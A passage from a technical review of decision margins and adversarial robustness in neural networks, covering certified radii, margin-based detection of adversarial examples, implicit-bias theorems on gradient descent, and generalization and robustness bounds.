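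The proved distances are larger with the full penalty in every row, by a factor of five in the ten-layer networks for traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The attack lengths show no consistent advantage for either method. Pushing the decision boundary away without enlarging the regions therefore gives poor guarantees, but those networks aren't necessarily less robust. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ranges from proved distance to attack length overlap, so either network could have the larger true margin. On traffic signs, the proved distance with the full penalty exceeds the attack length without it, so the boundary must be farther away with the full penalty.

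For the one-layer network on traffic signs, the penalty enlarged the regions so much that d_D was exact for 99.97% of test images, compared with 1.1% after ordinary training. Croce and colleagues used these exact distances to check the Carlini-Wagner attack. For 18.5% of the images, its perturbations were at least 10% longer than necessary. In their convolutional networks, however, d_D was provably exact for almost no images.

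On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm, adversarial training alone gave 73% clean accuracy and 47.5% accuracy under the strongest attacks. Certified accuracy, the share of images that verification could prove safe, was only 11.5%. Adding the penalty mainly improved certified accuracy, which rose to 46%. Accuracy under attack rose to 52%, while clean accuracy fell to 65%. On MNIST, raising the penalty's strength λ to 2 improved robustness and made verification faster, but at λ = 3 the classifier became less robust again.

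### Detecting attacks by their small margins

The same inequality limits how confident an adversarial example can be. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* to reject adversarial examples rather than to make the classifier robust to them.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to an input z with a different predicted class. At x, the original class leads the new one by at least the output margin of x. At z, the new class leads by at least the output margin of z. The gap between the two scores has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two margins, and it can change by at most √2·Lε. Hence

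margin of z ≤ √2·Lε − margin of x.

The defender never sees x, but the margin at x is not negative. A defender who refuses every input with an output margin below √2·Lε therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, except for exact ties, whatever method produced it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42.

The test also raises false alarms on clean images that have small margins. On CIFAR-10, with a network called SortNet that has a constant of 1, it caught every attack but refused 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. Zhang and colleagues compare this with refusing every input whose certified radius is below ε, which caused 59% false alarms at 0.3. But the two rules are equivalent if they use the same constant, because a margin is below √2·Lε exactly when the radius is below ε. The lower false alarm rate must therefore come from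 a different constant or a different way of computing the radius, rather than from the new inequality.

Ordinary networks have no useful global L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one from the input itself. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the input, within distance ε, and calculates L from the drop in margin. Most of the terms cancel when this estimate is substituted into the test, so the detector refuses an input exactly when the attack changes its predicted class. The rule makes sense even without the Lipschitz argument, because every adversarial example lies within ε of the original input, which has a different class. A second detector also searches for a nearby input with a larger margin and estimates L from there.

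| Network | ε | Attacks refused | Clean images refused | Attacks refused with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |

These figures are for the second detector. The high false-alarm rate at 0.5 is expected because most clean images on an ordinary network also have a boundary within that distance. Adversarial training of the VGG16 network moved the boundary farther from these images and cut the rate from 93.6% to 32.2%.

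The guarantee in the last column applies only if the estimated L is large enough, and checking that requires the margin of the original image. Researchers can check it in an experiment, but a defender can't tell which refusals the guarantee covers. The guaranteed share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to maximise the margin of the wrong class, the share on ImageNet at ε = 0.1 fell to 11.6%. The detector still refused 99% of those attacks, and an estimate of L that took more computation raised the guaranteed share to 92.6%.

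### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for one norm may guarantee little in another. A Euclidean radius of 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 image implies a radius of only about 0.0025 in the maximum norm, less than one colour step. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 1.74, about twelve times as large, to cover the common maximum-norm budget of 8/255. On the digits tested by Tsuzuku and colleagues, a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 guaranteed only 0.036 in the maximum norm. An earlier method designed for the maximum norm had certified more than 94% of the digits at a radius of 0.1.

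The guarantee also does not cover changes larger than its radius. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel, or turning it slightly, can change many pixel values by a large amount, although a person would hardly notice. Such a change usually lies far outside a Euclidean radius of 0.14, and the network may or may not classify the changed image correctly.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues report that a team found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Power iteration can also produce false certificates. It approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

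A certificate shows that a prediction is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog can have a large certified radius around that image. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes, but computing it requires labeled test images. For an unlabeled image, the defender can compute the radius but can't know whether the prediction is correct.

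## The view that ordinary training finds large margins by itself

Certified networks need special layers or a special loss. A more optimistic view is that ordinary training already enlarges a margin, so networks may become robust without either. Soudry and colleagues proved the claim about the margin for linear classifiers in 2018. If the training data are linearly separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns w towards the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, even though the loss contains no target margin and no penalty on w.

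This happens because the logistic loss shrinks exponentially at high scores. The loss of a point is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score multiplied by the label, and for large s this is nearly e^(−s). Once every point is on the correct side of the boundary, lengthening w lowers every loss, so w grows without limit. Suppose that two points have s = 1 and s = 2 when w has length 1. At length 10 they have s = 10 and s = 20, and the loss of the nearer point is about 22,000 times that of the other. Each point contributes to the update of w in proportion to its loss, so eventually only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, affect the direction of w.

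### The theorem for networks

Lyu and Li extended this result to neural networks, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, completed it. The theorem has four conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, so multiplying all its weights by c multiplies every score by c^L. ReLU networks qualify if only their first layer has offsets. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally break the condition.
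- The loss is exponential, e^(−s), or logistic.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- At some moment the loss is low enough. For the logistic loss, *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) gives the threshold as an average below (ln 2)/n over n training points. A point with a score of zero has a loss of ln 2, so a total below ln 2 means that the network classifies every point correctly.

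From then on, the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. Let θ be the list of all the weights and f(x; θ) the score. The limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin problem with θ in place of w. Solving it maximises the parameter-space margin, which is 1/‖θ‖^L when the weights are scaled so that the smallest output margin is 1.

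A KKT point (the letters stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) satisfies the constraints and the equation

θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights, no λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero for any training point whose output margin exceeds 1. A support vector machine satisfies the same equation in the form w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and there it guarantees the best solution. For a network it guarantees much less. Lyu and Li remark that one can easily construct cases in which gradient descent ends at a KKT point with a smaller margin than the best one.

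Their proof tracks a smoothed version of the margin, ln(1/total loss)/‖θ‖^L, for the exponential loss. With n training examples, the total loss lies between e^(−q) and n·e^(−q), where q is the smallest output margin. The smoothed margin is therefore below the true margin, q/‖θ‖^L, by at most (ln n)/‖θ‖^L, which shrinks to zero as the weights grow. Lyu and Li show that the smoothed margin never falls once the loss is low enough, and that it rises whenever the weights change direction. Because the smoothed margin has an upper limit, the changes in direction must slow down, and they show that the weights then come close to satisfying the KKT conditions.

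This left open the possibility that the direction keeps drifting forever, more and more slowly. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth function on which gradient flow circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for networks built from standard layers by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Each training example's output margin, divided by ‖θ‖^L, therefore converges as well. They observed this convergence on CIFAR images with a homogeneous version of AlexNet, and also with DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has offsets and skip connections.

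### Why the theorem raised hopes

Researchers studied this effect mainly to explain why networks predict well on new data, but Lyu and Li also connected it to robustness. In a fully connected ReLU network without offsets, the score changes by at most ‖θ‖^L per unit of Euclidean distance that the input moves. So the parameter-space margin is a lower bound on the distance from every training point to the boundary, and longer training raises this bound.

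They tested this by training convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data. With a constant step size, the parameter-space margin rose to about 0.00018. Because gradients shrink as the loss falls, they also tried a schedule that increases the step size to compensate. With this schedule, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin reached about 0.0012. They report noticeable gains in the distance to the boundary on both training and test images. If such gains were large and general, longer training would make an explicit margin penalty unnecessary.

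But a lower bound can rise without the boundary moving. In the small network with scores of 10x and x on the two sides of zero, the parameter-space margin was 0.049, while the nearest training point was at distance 1 from the boundary. Because the bound was about 20 times smaller than the actual distance, training could raise it a lot without making the network any more robust.

### One hundred clusters

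An example with k = 100 clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions shows how large the difference can be. The cluster centres μⱼ are at right angles to one another, and each has length √d = 100. Half are labelled +1 and half −1, and the centres themselves are the training points.

The best linear classifier has w = (1/d)Σyⱼμⱼ and no offset. It gives every centre a score of exactly 1 or −1, and its weight vector has length √(k/d) = 0.1, so every centre is at distance

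√(d/k) = 10

from the boundary. Yet any two centres are √(2d), or about 141, apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest centre has its boundary halfway, at a distance of

√(2d)/2 ≈ 71.

No classifier can have a margin larger than half the distance between two centres with different labels, because the point halfway between them can belong to only one class. The best linear margin is smaller than this limit by a factor of √(k/2), or about 7.

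Subtracting (1/k)Σyⱼμⱼ from a positive centre shows where the factor comes from. This moves the input by 1% of a centre's length along each of the 100 directions, away from the positive centres and towards the negative ones. Each move has length 1 and lowers the linear score by 0.01, so together they lower it by 1, which is enough to reach the boundary. Because the moves are at right angles, their total length is only √100 = 10, by Pythagoras' theorem.

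A network with hidden units can avoid this weakness, but doing so reduces its parameter-space margin. Consider three two-layer ReLU networks, all of which give every centre a score of exactly 1 or −1:

- The averaging network has one hidden unit per class. The weights of each unit are the sum of that class's centres, divided by d.
- The cluster network has one unit per centre, with weights μⱼ/d and no offset.
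- The selective network has one unit per centre, with weights 2μⱼ/d and an offset of −1. Each unit outputs 1 at its own centre and stays off until the input has moved at least halfway towards that centre.

The table gives the shortest weights that produce each set of scores, after balancing the two layers.

| Network | Squared length of all weights | Parameter-space margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
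| Averaging | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Cluster | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Selective | 200 | 0.005 | 50 |

The parameter-space margin is a valid lower bound on the input margin in every row, but it ranks the networks in the opposite order. The averaging network's parameter-space margin is 700 times as large as the selective network's, yet the smallest perturbation that defeats it is only one fifth as long.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) motivate their proof in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* with a comparison of this kind. They place one training point on each of the d coordinate axes. A selective network then withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2. Removing the offsets and halving the hidden weights reduces the norm of the weights without changing any training score, but a perturbation of length 2√2 is then enough to reverse the prediction, however large d is.

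### Proofs that training finds the fragile network

Comparing three hand-built networks does not show which one training finds. But Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point is fragile for two-layer ReLU networks, so the trained network is fragile whichever KKT point gradient flow reaches.

The training set has m points of length √d, where m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and p is the largest absolute dot product between two of the points. Let c be the share of the rarer label. By the theorem, subtracting a single vector z, proportional to Σyᵢxᵢ, from the positive points and adding it to the negative ones reverses the prediction for every training point. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If no dot product exceeds d/2, there is also a robust network, a selective one with one unit per training point, that withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

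The proof uses the KKT equation, which makes the weights of each hidden unit a weighted sum of training points. Because the points are nearly orthogonal, subtracting z from a positive point raises the input to every unit that contributes negatively to the score and never raises the input to a unit that contributes positively. Some of the negative units may be off at the starting point, but the KKT equation limits how far below zero their inputs can be, so a short first part of the move brings them all to the point of switching on. The rest of the move lowers the score from 1 to −1 or less. It doesn't have to be long, because the negative units must be strong enough in total to give the negative training points an output margin of 1.

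The limit on m, the number of training points, allows 3,333 exactly orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, but only about a dozen random ones. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger sets of random points, using up to d^1.5 points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the points ended up within 10% of the smallest output margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d reversed the predictions for all of those points. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the perturbation's length.

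A result about training points leaves the more important case open, since attackers perturb new inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar theorem for test points. Their data come from k clusters with centres of length √d, and each coordinate of a point differs from its centre by random noise of standard deviation σ, which is at most 1. With at least k(ln d)² training points, enough to include every cluster, the following holds with high probability for every KKT point once d is large enough:

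- The network classifies nearly all test points correctly.
- A single vector, proportional to Σyⱼμⱼ and no longer than a constant times √(d/(c²k)), reverses nearly all of those predictions.

Here c is the share of clusters with the rarer label. A selective network, by contrast, classifies nearly all test points correctly and withstands perturbations of √d/8. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training point is also this accurate and withstands perturbations of the same size, up to a constant factor. The fragility therefore doesn't come from the data.

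The linear classifier in the cluster example illustrates the idea of the proof. Its score changes with movement along all k centre directions, whereas near any one input the selective network's score changes along only one. Frei and colleagues use the KKT equation to show that every cluster contributes to the hidden weights with roughly the same total strength. The network therefore predicts well on new points from every cluster, but it also stays sensitive to all k directions. The same perturbation fools every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width. Researchers have long observed in practice that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images and that perturbations can carry over from one network to another.

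The theorem also limits the number of clusters, the noise and the overlap between centres, which makes its conditions hard to meet at realistic sizes. For d = 10,000 and exactly orthogonal centres, it allows 100 clusters only if σ is below about 0.0024. A typical point is then 0.24 from its centre, while the centres are 141 apart. At σ = 1, d must be much larger before the conditions allow even one cluster. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant in the perturbation's length, so it doesn't establish the figure of 10 for a trained network in the example.

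Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training, which real training may never approach. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, instead analyse a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent on a simplified network, with the output weights fixed and the hidden weights starting close to zero. Each hidden unit comes to point along a nearly equally weighted average of cluster centres. This is essentially the averaging network, and perturbations of order √(d/k) defeat it. The result confirms, in this setting, a conjecture about ReLU networks from Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024).

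### Training that finds the robust network

If averaging is the problem, making each hidden unit learn a single cluster should solve it. Li and colleagues train the network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, then derive the class from the cluster. The units are still ordinary ReLUs, but the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best order possible. This method requires training data labeled by cluster. For real images, that would mean using finer categories, and Li and colleagues report that such labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

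Min and Vidal keep the class labels and change the hidden units instead. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, replaces a unit's output ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input x of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p−1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and the unit's weights w. The two are equal at p = 1. A higher p weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

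This changes what the units learn early in training. When the weights start very small, they first change direction and only later grow. At p = 1, every centre that activates a unit pulls on it equally, so the unit turns towards the average of its class. At higher p, each centre's pull is proportional to the (p−1)th power of its cosine with the unit. If a unit has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with two centres, the nearer centre pulls nine times as hard at p = 3, and the unit is likely to end up pointing at that centre alone.

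Units that each represent one cluster don't guarantee robustness by themselves, as the 14 in the table shows. But pReLU units also respond very weakly to small moves towards their centres. In the cluster example, if an attacker moves a positive input by 1% towards each of the 50 negative centres, the total response of the negative units rises by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 at p = 1, but by only 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005 at p = 3.

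Min and Vidal use centres of length 1, so their distances must be multiplied by √d to compare them with the example. They show that, with little noise, the averaging classifier fails at a radius of about 1/√k and the pReLU classifier at about √2/2. For 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the scaled radii are about 10, which is the best linear margin, and 71, which is half the distance between centres.

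The claim that training produces these two classifiers was still a conjecture in 2024. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the pReLU half of the conjecture for every p above 2. They also proved that no classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of radius √2/2, so the trained network is nearly as robust as any classifier can be. The proof assumes gradient flow from small, balanced weights, an equal number of training points from each cluster, exactly orthogonal centres, and little noise. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the limit. An ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression were all much less robust.

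The evidence on real data is preliminary. In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, so each class contains five digits as natural clusters. As p increased, robust accuracy against an adaptive version of projected gradient descent rose, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain the gain. pReLU networks were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the classes have no such known clusters.

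### Halving the gap by squaring the steps

Even where training does lead to the best input margin, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study about the smallest case there is. The training set is x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the score is

ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

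The largest possible input margin is 1, with the boundary at zero. Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, which puts the boundary at zero. In this example, training therefore finds the largest input margin by itself, as one might hope from the implicit-bias theorem. Gradient descent with a small fixed step size converges to the same direction, but for almost all starting weights the gap between the input margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

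In the late stage of training, each unit is active at only one of the two points, and the boundary is at

x\* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

A unit's weight and offset change by equal amounts at each step, and these amounts shrink exponentially as its score grows. If one unit starts with a larger weight, its point has a lower loss, so the other unit changes faster until the two losses are nearly equal. By then the offsets differ, and their difference approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The boundary can approach zero only because the denominator in the expression for its position grows, at a rate of ln t. Halving the boundary's distance from zero therefore requires doubling ln t, which means roughly squaring the number of steps.

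With a common way of setting the starting weights, the offsets are zero. The boundary then begins in the best possible place if w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, and training moves it away. Suppose the starting weights are w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.4 and the step size is 0.05. Solving the update rules approximately gives the following input margins:

| Steps | Input margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.81 |
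| 1 million | 0.90 |
| 100 billion | 0.95 |

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with random starting weights. In 2,368 of them the network learned to classify both points, and all of those eventually reached the balanced stage. In about a tenth of the successful trials, the difference between the offsets approached a limit of at least 1. For the margin in such a trial to come within 0.01 of the best, the denominator would have to reach about 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

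They call the rate prohibitively slow, which is true for anyone who needs nearly the best margin. In this example, though, the margin never falls far below 0.8, which would be good enough for many purposes. The slow rate is a much milder problem than the fragility that Frei and colleagues describe, where even infinitely long training leaves the boundary too close to the data. For linear classifiers, dividing each step by the current loss improves the rate to 1/t, and another method, which also rescales the weights, makes the gap shrink exponentially. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a network, such long steps could overshoot or permanently switch units off.

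### Margins over weights and margins over inputs

The theorems can look contradictory because they reach opposite conclusions about robustness, though all of them describe training without a margin penalty. Except for the two-point problem, the table gives their results on the scale of the cluster example, with points or centres of length √d.

| Result | Hidden units | Training labels | Input margin of the trained network |
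|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | ReLU | Class | At most of order √(d/m), for m training points |
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU | Class | At most of order √(d/k), for k clusters |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU | Class | At most of order √(d/k) |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU | Cluster | Of order √d |
| Min and Vidal | pReLU, p > 2 | Class | Close to √(2d)/2, the best possible |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Two ReLUs | Class | Approaches the best possible, at rate 1/ln t |

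The implicit-bias theorem concerns a margin over weights, but an attacker changes inputs. For a linear classifier, the margin over weights equals the margin over inputs, because the weight vector w is also the slope of the score. In a network, ‖θ‖ also includes offsets, which don't make the score steeper. In the cluster example, offsets account for half of the selective network's squared weight length of 200. They protect the network by keeping the other 99 units switched off near each centre, but minimising ‖θ‖ penalises them.

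The choice of hidden unit determines which arrangement has the shorter weights. Take centres of length 1 and require a score of 1 or −1 at each. With pReLU units and no offsets, one unit per class needs a squared weight length of 4(k/2)^(p/2), and one unit per cluster needs 2k. For k = 100 the figures are:

| p | One unit per class | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
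| 3 | 1,414 | 200 |

The two arrangements tie at p = 2, which is also where Min and Vidal's theorem begins to apply. Above that value, the arrangement with the larger margin over weights also has the larger margin over inputs. Min and Vidal prove their theorem differently. They use squared error as the loss, which makes the scores approach fixed targets instead of growing forever, so the implicit-bias theorem does not apply. Their result depends on the directions that the units take early in training, and hence on the small starting weights.

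The positive and negative results therefore differ in whether their assumptions lead hidden units to represent clusters separately. Width makes no difference in the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, and more training points from the same clusters don't help either. With ReLU units and class labels, robustness falls as the number of clusters k grows, by a factor of √(k/2) in the linear example. Training on cluster labels removes this loss, and so does using pReLU units with p above 2. In the problem that Smorodinsky and colleagues study, each class has a single training point, so averaging over the class gives the point itself and does no harm.

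## The view that training-set margins do not explain robustness

Even when training finds a large margin, that margin is measured on the training points, whereas an attacker perturbs new inputs. Sceptics doubt that training-set margins explain much about robustness to such attacks. They argue that margin theory concerns errors on ordinary inputs, that many networks have too few parameters to fit their data smoothly, and that the data may require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The most recent argument is that small margins are a symptom of how networks represent classes.

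### What a margin bound promises

Margins matter in learning theory mainly because they limit the error on new inputs. Suppose a network learns from n examples and every input has Euclidean length at most B. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with high probability and for every threshold κ > 0,

share of new inputs misclassified ≤ share of training points with output margin at most κ + BR/(κ√n),

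leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for sampling error. R is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance of the weights from reference values fixed in advance. The threshold κ plays a part like that of slack in a support vector machine. Raising it shrinks the second term but counts more training points as violations.

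The ratio R/κ matters more than the margin alone. Bartlett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, and the output margins looked much the same. After they divided the margins by R, those for the random labels were smaller. No network can predict random labels on new images.

The theorem applies to new inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, but not to perturbed inputs. A network with a low error rate can still have many adversarial examples. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, their network made no errors on ten million new ones. It still misclassified some points on the spheres, because its decision boundary, an ellipsoid, lay on the wrong side of one sphere or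 the other along most of its axes.

One can extend the bound to perturbed inputs if the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed at L in advance. A perturbation of length r lowers an output margin by at most √2·Lr. The same proof, with the threshold raised by that amount, then limits the share of new inputs that such a perturbation can flip:

share flipped or misclassified ≤ share of training points with output margin at most κ + √2·Lr, plus the same second term.

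So training margins can be informative about robustness on new inputs, provided L is small. In an ordinary network, the computable L is so large that √2·Lr exceeds almost every training margin, which puts the bound above 1.

Bartlett and colleagues suggested a connection between margins and adversarial examples. They added uniform noise at scale 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, and 5.86% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.04% for high-margin images. Within one network, low-margin images are evidently more fragile. But random noise mostly misses the directions an attacker would choose, and the test doesn't compare different networks.

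### How margins fared as predictors

If margins explained even ordinary test error, networks with larger margins should do better on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, which differed in depth, width, learning rate and four other settings. They trained every network to the same low loss, then ranked the networks by various measures and by the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

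| Measure (lower should mean a smaller gap) | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues | −0.537 | 23% |
| One divided by the output margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |
| The true gap with a little noise added | 0.714 | 86% |

The path norm adds up products of weights along every route through the network. Sharpness measures how easily a small change to the weights spoils the fit to the training data. The output margin did little better than chance, and the spectral bound did much worse than chance. The spectral bound was wrong about changes in all seven settings, most of all depth. It therefore doesn't explain why some networks predict better than others, though this doesn't refute the theorem, since an upper bound can rise while the error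 falls.

Dividing by the margin doesn't make such measures dependable either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network on small pictures of clothes and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. Test error hardly changed, but the path norm divided by the margin behaved very differently. With one optimiser, it fell steadily as the training set grew, while with another it was about a million times smaller and fell and then rose. It also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example, rising under one optimiser and falling under the other.

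In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) found that input margins fail to predict test accuracy on most tasks in a benchmark of 550 networks, even though these margins seem closer to what an attacker cares about. They got much better predictions by measuring the distance to the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. As an example of a direction to ignore, they give changes to the border pixels of handwritten digit images, which are black in every training image. A nearby boundary in that direction makes no difference to ordinary test images.

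An attacker can change the border pixels, though. In the two-cluster example, a boundary tilted by 89 degrees was only 0.017 from each cluster's centre. Along the horizontal axis, where the data vary, the distance is 1 at any tilt below 90 degrees. The margin that predicts accuracy can therefore be large even when the margin that limits attacks is tiny.

### A large training margin made of noise

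Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, object to the method of proof behind nearly all these bounds. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, stopping each run when 99% of the training points had an output margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the margin bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weights grew. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

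Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every classifier in some set at once. To show how this can fail, Nagarajan and Kolter construct a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, u has length 1/√n, and n is the number of training points. The noise part has very many coordinates and a squared length of about 32. One gradient step from zero sets the weights on the signal part to 2nu and the weights on the noise part to the sum of the training points' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

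On a training point, the signal contributes 4 to the output margin. The noise contributes another 32, because the point's own noise is stored in the weights. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing and the margin is about 4, so the classifier predicts well. But reversing the noise in every training point changes the margins to 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all the reversed points wrong. The reversed training set was as likely to occur as the real one. A guarantee that covers both therefore has to allow for an error of nearly 100%, even if it considers only the classifiers that training actually produces.

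The example also shows how training margins can mislead about robustness. The weight vector has length 6√n, so with n = 100 the Euclidean distances to the boundary are roughly as follows:

| Classifier | Training points | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on signal and noise | 0.60 | 0.067 |
| Using the signal only | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The trained classifier has nearly the largest training margin of any hyperplane through the origin, so a hard-margin support vector machine without an offset would find practically the same boundary. Yet on new inputs, the classifier's margin is only a third of what the signal alone would give. Its training margin is larger because the classifier has memorised noise.

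Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect without the artificial split between signal and noise. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its error on new points fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, the network still gave it the old class, and so got all of these points wrong. The boundary mostly ran between the spheres near new points, but the network had pushed it too far from the training points.

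Nagarajan and Kolter's examples show that one can't generally infer the margins of new inputs from training margins. The examples don't prove that the same happens with photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter also point out that uniform convergence may still work for training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

### Bounds for robust error

Other theorists have answered the objection about perturbed inputs by measuring the training margins after an attack. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results. Farnia and colleagues gave a bound for particular attacks, but an extra factor made it very loose. Xiao and colleagues removed this factor. For perturbations of length up to ε, their theorem has the same form as an ordinary margin bound, except that it counts the training points whose output margin is at most κ after the worst perturbation and replaces the input length B with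 B + ε.

The second change is small. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels has a length of at most 28, so with B = 28 a budget of 1 raises the complexity term by less than 4%. By this bound, robustness should carry over to new inputs almost as well as accuracy does, but in practice it carries over much less well. More, Das and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Order Matter* that continued adversarial training can keep improving the robust loss on the training set while robustness on the test set gets worse. This is consistent with the theorem, because the complexity term is still far too large for the bound to be informative about real networks.

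These bounds fix the flaw in the margin view's reasoning, since large enough robust margins on enough training points would guarantee robustness on new ones. They can also suggest better training methods. Jin and colleagues derive a bound that accounts for correlations between weights, penalise those correlations during adversarial training, and report more robust networks. This result is stronger evidence for the penalty than for the bound, which could be too loose to explain the gain.

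### The law of robustness

A different objection concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. It takes only about n parameters to fit n labels, but the law requires about nd to fit them smoothly. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. A network with 10 million parameters would need a constant of order 3.9, on a scale where inputs have length about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1.

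The proof starts from an assumption about the inputs called isoperimetry, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states as follows. For any function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. A smooth function of a high-dimensional input is therefore almost constant. To fit noisy labels it has to vary in step with the noise at n separate points, and for any one function the probability of this is roughly exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants. A family with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again up to logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

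The law assumes that the labels are noisy and that the model's mean squared training error is below σ², the average variance of a label given its input. If every input determines its label, σ² is zero and the law does not apply. It also does not apply to a model that leaves the noisy points misfitted, as a soft-margin SVM with a small C does, and the law is a good reason to leave them that way.

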